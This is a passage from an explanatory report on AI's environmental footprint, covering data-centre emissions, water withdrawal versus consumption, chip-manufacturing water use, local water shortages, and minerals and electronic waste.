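Total emissions, about 320 million tonnes, are close to the 350 million that the IEA expects in 2035. Coal supplies a fifth of the electricity but causes more than half of the emissions. Most of this coal power is in China, so American deals for nuclear and gas power do not reduce the largest source of emissions.

Nuclear power will make little difference before 2030. The IEA expects nuclear generation for data centres to rise from 75 to nearly 120 TWh. If all of this increase replaced gas, it would avoid about 18 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 6% of the total. The reopened 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island would account for 2–3 million tonnes of that. Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania does less for the climate, because that plant was already running and its other customers must now find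 power elsewhere.

Small modular reactors could matter more in the 2030s. Plans to supply data centres with them had reached 45 gigawatts by January 2026. If developers built them all, the reactors could generate about 350 TWh a year, roughly as much as gas will in 2030. But the first commercial units should start only around 2030, and some of the plans are only preliminary agreements.

Onsite gas plants could raise emissions. Developers have plans for over 100 gigawatts, but the IEA expects only 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because turbines break down and need maintenance, owners must build more than they use, so this capacity would serve 9–20 gigawatts of demand. At the IEA's assumed turbine efficiency of 40% and a typical load, these plants would emit around 30–60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the data centres would otherwise have used average American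 grid power, the net increase would be perhaps 7–16 million tonnes.

Contracts and offsets can change a company's reported emissions much more than its actual ones. Data centre companies have signed renewable power contracts equal to almost half of the sector's electricity consumption, but renewables generate only about 30% of the electricity data centres use. A data centre with a contract for solar power still draws on other power stations at night. Like an offset, the contract cuts global emissions only if it pays for something that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as building a new solar farm. The farm can be far from the data centre.

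Google and Microsoft aim to match their consumption with low-emission power every hour by 2030, which is stricter than matching yearly totals. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can meet up to 80% of hourly demand at about the same cost as yearly matching. The last 20% is more expensive because it needs more storage.

Moving work to cleaner hours has a limited effect. If the work that can wait is mainly training, which uses 20–40% of AI's energy, the 2025 report's saving of nearly 30% shrinks to at most 6–12% across all AI. Pausing work is also expensive. At the ten-year costs above, leaving a kilowatt of AI capacity idle for an hour wastes about 50 cents of investment and saves 6 cents of electricity. Batteries avoid this by letting the chips keep running. The IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

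## How much water and material does AI consume?

Power stations use water as well as fuel, so AI's growing demand for electricity increases its water use too. Published estimates of this water use differ more than tenfold, largely because some count withdrawal and others count consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part the user does not return, mostly because it evaporates. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open AI models, counts consumption because consumption is more closely linked to local scarcity. Withdrawal matters more to a water company, which needs pipes and pumps big enough for everything its customers take.

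### Where AI uses water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which many data centres remove with cooling towers. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two water loops. A closed loop carries heat from the server room to a chiller, and an open loop carries it from there to the tower, where part of the water evaporates. The remaining water grows saltier with each pass, so after three to ten passes the operator drains it and adds clean water, often of drinking quality. About 80% of the water withdrawn evaporates. A company can therefore truthfully advertise closed-loop cooling while its towers evaporate a lot of water.

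Other data centres blow outside air over the servers and add water only in hot or dry weather. Meta's data centres consumed an average of 0.2 litres of water per kWh of server energy and Google's about 1 litre. A commercial centre in Arizona consumed 9 litres per kWh in summer.

Power stations that run on coal, gas or nuclear fuel also need cooling. American power generation withdraws about 44 litres of water per kilowatt-hour and consumes about 3. Most of the water returns to the river, somewhat warmer. Chip factories need ultrapure water to process silicon wafers and additional water to cool the plant.

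### The forecast of "trillions of litres"

The 2025 report, citing Li and colleagues, warns that AI's water consumption could reach "trillions of litres by 2027". Li and colleagues did forecast 4.2–6.6 trillion litres (4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres) for 2027, but that was for water withdrawal. Their forecast for consumption was 380–600 billion litres (0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres), about a tenth as much.

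The calculation begins with a forecast by the researcher Alex de Vries that AI servers would use 85–134 TWh in 2027. Adding 10% for the buildings' overhead gives 93.5–147.4 TWh. Li and colleagues multiplied these amounts by typical rates of water use:

- Cooling consumes about 1 litre per kWh of server energy, or 0.09–0.14 billion cubic metres.
- Power stations consume 3.14 litres per kWh, or 0.29–0.46 billion cubic metres.
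- Power stations withdraw 43.83 litres per kWh, or 4.10–6.46 billion cubic metres.

Power stations account for about three-quarters of the water consumption and 98% of the withdrawal. Almost all of the trillions of litres withdrawn pass through power stations and return to their source.

Other writers have made similar mistakes. *Expert Assessment* correctly describes the 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres as withdrawal but compares it with Denmark's yearly withdrawal, which it calls "consumption". *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a paper on accounting for AI's water use, calls the 4.2–6.6 billion figure AI's "water footprint", a term that normally means consumption.

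The correct figure may still be too low, because AI's electricity use has grown faster than de Vries expected. Gartner estimates that AI servers will use about 175 TWh in 2026, well above his range for 2027. At Li and colleagues' rates, they would consume about 780 billion litres of water that year. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory uses a higher rate for American power stations, 4.35 litres per kWh, which would bring the total to about 1 trillion litres. AI could therefore consume more than a trillion litres in 2027, although the cited source did not predict this.

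### Later estimates

Lawrence Berkeley estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more. In 2025 the IEA put the total for all the world's data centres at about 560 billion litres a year. Roughly two-thirds of that was for energy supply, a quarter for cooling, and most of the rest for chip-making. *The Carbon and Water Footprints of Data Centers and What This Could Mean for Artificial Intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) gives an estimate for AI alone. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only cooling in the United States.

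| Estimate | Year of use | What it covers | Water consumed (billion litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2023 | US data centres, cooling | 66 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2023 | US data centres, electricity | nearly 800 |
| IEA | about 2023 | All data centres: cooling, energy supply and chips | 560 |
| De Vries-Gao | 2025 | AI worldwide: cooling and electricity | 310–760 |
| Li and colleagues | 2027 | AI worldwide: cooling and electricity | 380–600 |
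| Han and colleagues | 2030 | US data centres, cooling | 230–420 |

Lawrence Berkeley's figure for electricity in one country is higher than the IEA's total for the world, so the two must cover different things. The IEA's total implies about 1 litre per kWh for energy supply, less than a quarter of the Lawrence Berkeley rate. The difference is most likely due to evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, which many studies include. Attributing all of that evaporation to electricity is debatable, since reservoirs also store water for farms and cities. At the IEA's rate, AI would consume about 370 billion litres in 2026 instead of 1 trillion.

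Estimates for a single request have the same problem. Google reports that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, but this covers only on-site cooling. Generating the 0.24 Wh of electricity that the prompt uses would consume another 0.75 millilitres at the American average rate, for a total of about 1 millilitre.

Li and colleagues had estimated that GPT-3 consumed 10–50 millilitres of water per medium-length response. Their estimate is higher than Google's mostly because they assumed each response used 4 Wh of energy, about 17 times Google's figure. They estimated that training GPT-3 consumed 5.4 million litres, including 700,000 on site. Even at their high rates, it would take 110–540 million responses to consume as much water as training.

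### Water for making chips

Bengio and colleagues used Intel's Ocotillo plant in Arizona as their example of chip-making. The plant withdrew 10,561 million litres of water in 2023 and consumed 1,896 million, figures that match Intel's *2023-24 Corporate Responsibility Report*. Bengio and colleagues assumed that a household uses 144 litres a day and concluded that the plant withdrew as much water as 200,000 households. But the 144 litres come from the European Environment Agency's *Water is life* (2018), where they are the average supply per person, not per household.

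One person therefore receives 52,560 litres a year, and the plant withdrew as much water as about 201,000 people receive. That is the supply of roughly 90,000 European households, which average a little over two people each. The water that Ocotillo consumed equals the supply of 36,000 people, but this comparison understates the plant's use relative to that of households, because it excludes the water the plant returned and includes the water households return, which is most of their supply.

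Ocotillo sends 82% of its water back for treatment, but the plant is in an area of high water stress. Intel describes its water use in the United States as "net positive", meaning that it returns and restores, through conservation projects, more water in total than it uses. Because Intel calculates this for the whole country, a surplus in Oregon could hide a shortage in Arizona.

None of these totals measures AI's water use. Intel makes processors for laptops, ordinary servers, network equipment and cars, and does not break down the plant's water use by product. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, but it has many other customers.

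TSMC's water use per unit of product was 25.2% higher in 2023 than in 2010, according to the 2025 report. The whole increase came in a single year, as TSMC's *2022 Annual Report* shows that the figure was still slightly below its 2010 level in 2022. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* shows that water use per unit had fallen to 14.3% above the 2010 level by 2024, against a target of 2.7% below it.

The company blamed the economic cycle, which had left some of its capacity unused. A factory running below capacity still needs much of its usual water, so it uses more per wafer. If orders for AI chips fill the factories, water per unit should fall even as total use rises. The company measures water use per layer of circuitry on a wafer, so the figure does not show the extra water needed for chips with more layers.

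### Small totals and local shortages

Andy Masley, who blogs about AI and the environment, argues that people overestimate AI's water use, since farms, golf courses and factories use far more. The totals support his argument. Europe's economies use about 243 billion cubic metres of water a year and return over 140 billion of it, according to the European Environment Agency. They therefore consume around 100 billion cubic metres, a hundred times the 1 billion cubic metres (a trillion litres) that AI might consume worldwide in 2026.

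Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, is the best-known advocate of the opposing view and a co-author of both *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. He and his colleagues worry mainly about the hottest days of the year, when cooling systems evaporate the most water and other customers also want more. They do not dispute that the total water used for cooling each year is "relatively modest", but a data centre's demand on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. The local water company needs enough capacity for that day, even if the data centre uses little water for most of the year.

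*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) finds that one facility's peak demand can take 30% or more of a water utility's capacity. The burden varies more than a thousandfold between sites, depending on the size of the utility, the share of water that evaporates and how high demand peaks. In Newton County, Georgia, an official at the water authority told an interviewer that it didn't have enough water after a developer asked for 23 million litres a day, which could have used up the county's spare supply.

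Han and colleagues expect American data centres to account for 0.6–1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, but 4–7% of what those systems' users consume. The second share is larger because data centres evaporate about 75% of their water, while other users consume around 12%. Meeting data centres' peak demand would require 2.6–5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 3.8 billion. For these forecasts, the researchers assume that water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level. If it fell by 10% a year, only 0.9–2.3 billion litres a day of new capacity would be needed.

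The cost would be on the order of $10 billion, and at most $58 billion. Technology companies can afford this, since it is a small part of what they are investing in data centres. Time is a harder constraint. One water project in Indiana will take about six years, so a data centre there may not run at full capacity until 2031. Finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years.

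The effect of each litre also depends on where it is used. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water taken from dry places. An average server there has roughly nine times the footprint of one elsewhere in the country.

Masley's argument and Ren's are largely compatible. A country can have plenty of water while one county runs short, because moving water over long distances is rarely practical. Ren also wants companies to report the water used to generate their electricity, which would greatly increase the totals. But that water often comes from a different river, so the larger totals are little help in judging whether a town can supply its data centre. Local officials would find each site's peak demand more useful,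 but operators rarely disclose it. Fewer than a third of operators measure how much water they use per unit of computing.

### Saving water or saving electricity

A data centre can avoid evaporating water by using dry cooling, which works like a car radiator, but dry cooling uses more electricity. At one technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25–35% compared with dry cooling when the grid is at its summer peak. A campus that draws 100 megawatts with evaporative cooling would need 133–154 megawatts with dry cooling.

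Generating the extra electricity also consumes water. For every kilowatt-hour that the campus would otherwise use, dry cooling adds a third to a half of a kilowatt-hour, which evaporates 1.0–1.7 litres at average American power stations. Google's cooling systems consume as much on average per kilowatt-hour over a year. Cooling towers can evaporate several times more on a hot day, so dry cooling probably still saves water overall, but far less than the reduction in the data centre's own water use. If the extra power comes from wind or solar panels, almost all of that reduction is a real saving.

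Han and colleagues suggest that water and power companies plan together. A data centre could cool by evaporating water during the few hours when electricity is scarcest, and switch to dry cooling when power is plentiful but the water system is under strain. It would need equipment for both methods.

Scheduling work to save carbon can increase water use. Solar power is most abundant around midday, when the heat makes cooling towers evaporate more water. Running the same job at night would save cooling water but might use electricity from coal or gas. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's electricity over five days in April 2022, so an operator there could not cut both by tracking only one.

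### Hardware, minerals and waste

The 2025 report says that embodied emissions, those not caused by running the equipment, can be up to half of a model's total, citing a study of Meta's AI by Wu and colleagues. The estimate is rough because Wu and colleagues had no manufacturing data for Meta's AI servers. They assumed instead that making each server caused about two tonnes of emissions, the figure for a high-end Apple desktop computer.

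The embodied share of emissions grows as electricity becomes cleaner. If making the equipment causes 30 tonnes of emissions and running it causes 70, halving the running emissions raises the embodied share from 30% to 46%.

Cleaner electricity does not remove all the emissions from chip factories either. Intel counts all of Ocotillo's purchased electricity as renewable, yet the plant emitted 230,200 tCO2e directly in 2023. Fluorinated gases, which factories use to etch wafers and clean equipment, made up 40% of this, and burning fuel produced 36%. As with water, nobody can work out AI chips' share of these emissions without production data that manufacturers keep secret.

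The 2025 report gives no figures for the minerals used in AI hardware or the waste from discarded hardware. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres' demand for copper and silicon in 2030 could equal about 2% of the world's current demand for each. It put the share at over 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium, a metal used in power electronics. Nearly all refined gallium comes from China, so a supply interruption is a more immediate concern than depletion. These estimates cover all data centres, and AI's share is unknown.

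In *E-waste Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Peng Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2–5.0 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, so even the high estimate is less than 1% of all electronic waste over the period. The estimate covers servers but not cooling or power equipment. Wang and colleagues calculated that reusing parts, recycling and keeping servers longer could cut the waste by 16–86%.

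Keeping servers longer means using more electricity for the same work. At the current pace of improvement in AI chips, a three-year-old chip needs more than twice as much electricity as a new one. Replacing it saves electricity but adds to waste and manufacturing emissions. Which choice is better for the climate depends on how clean the local electricity is and how much carbon is emitted in making the new chip.
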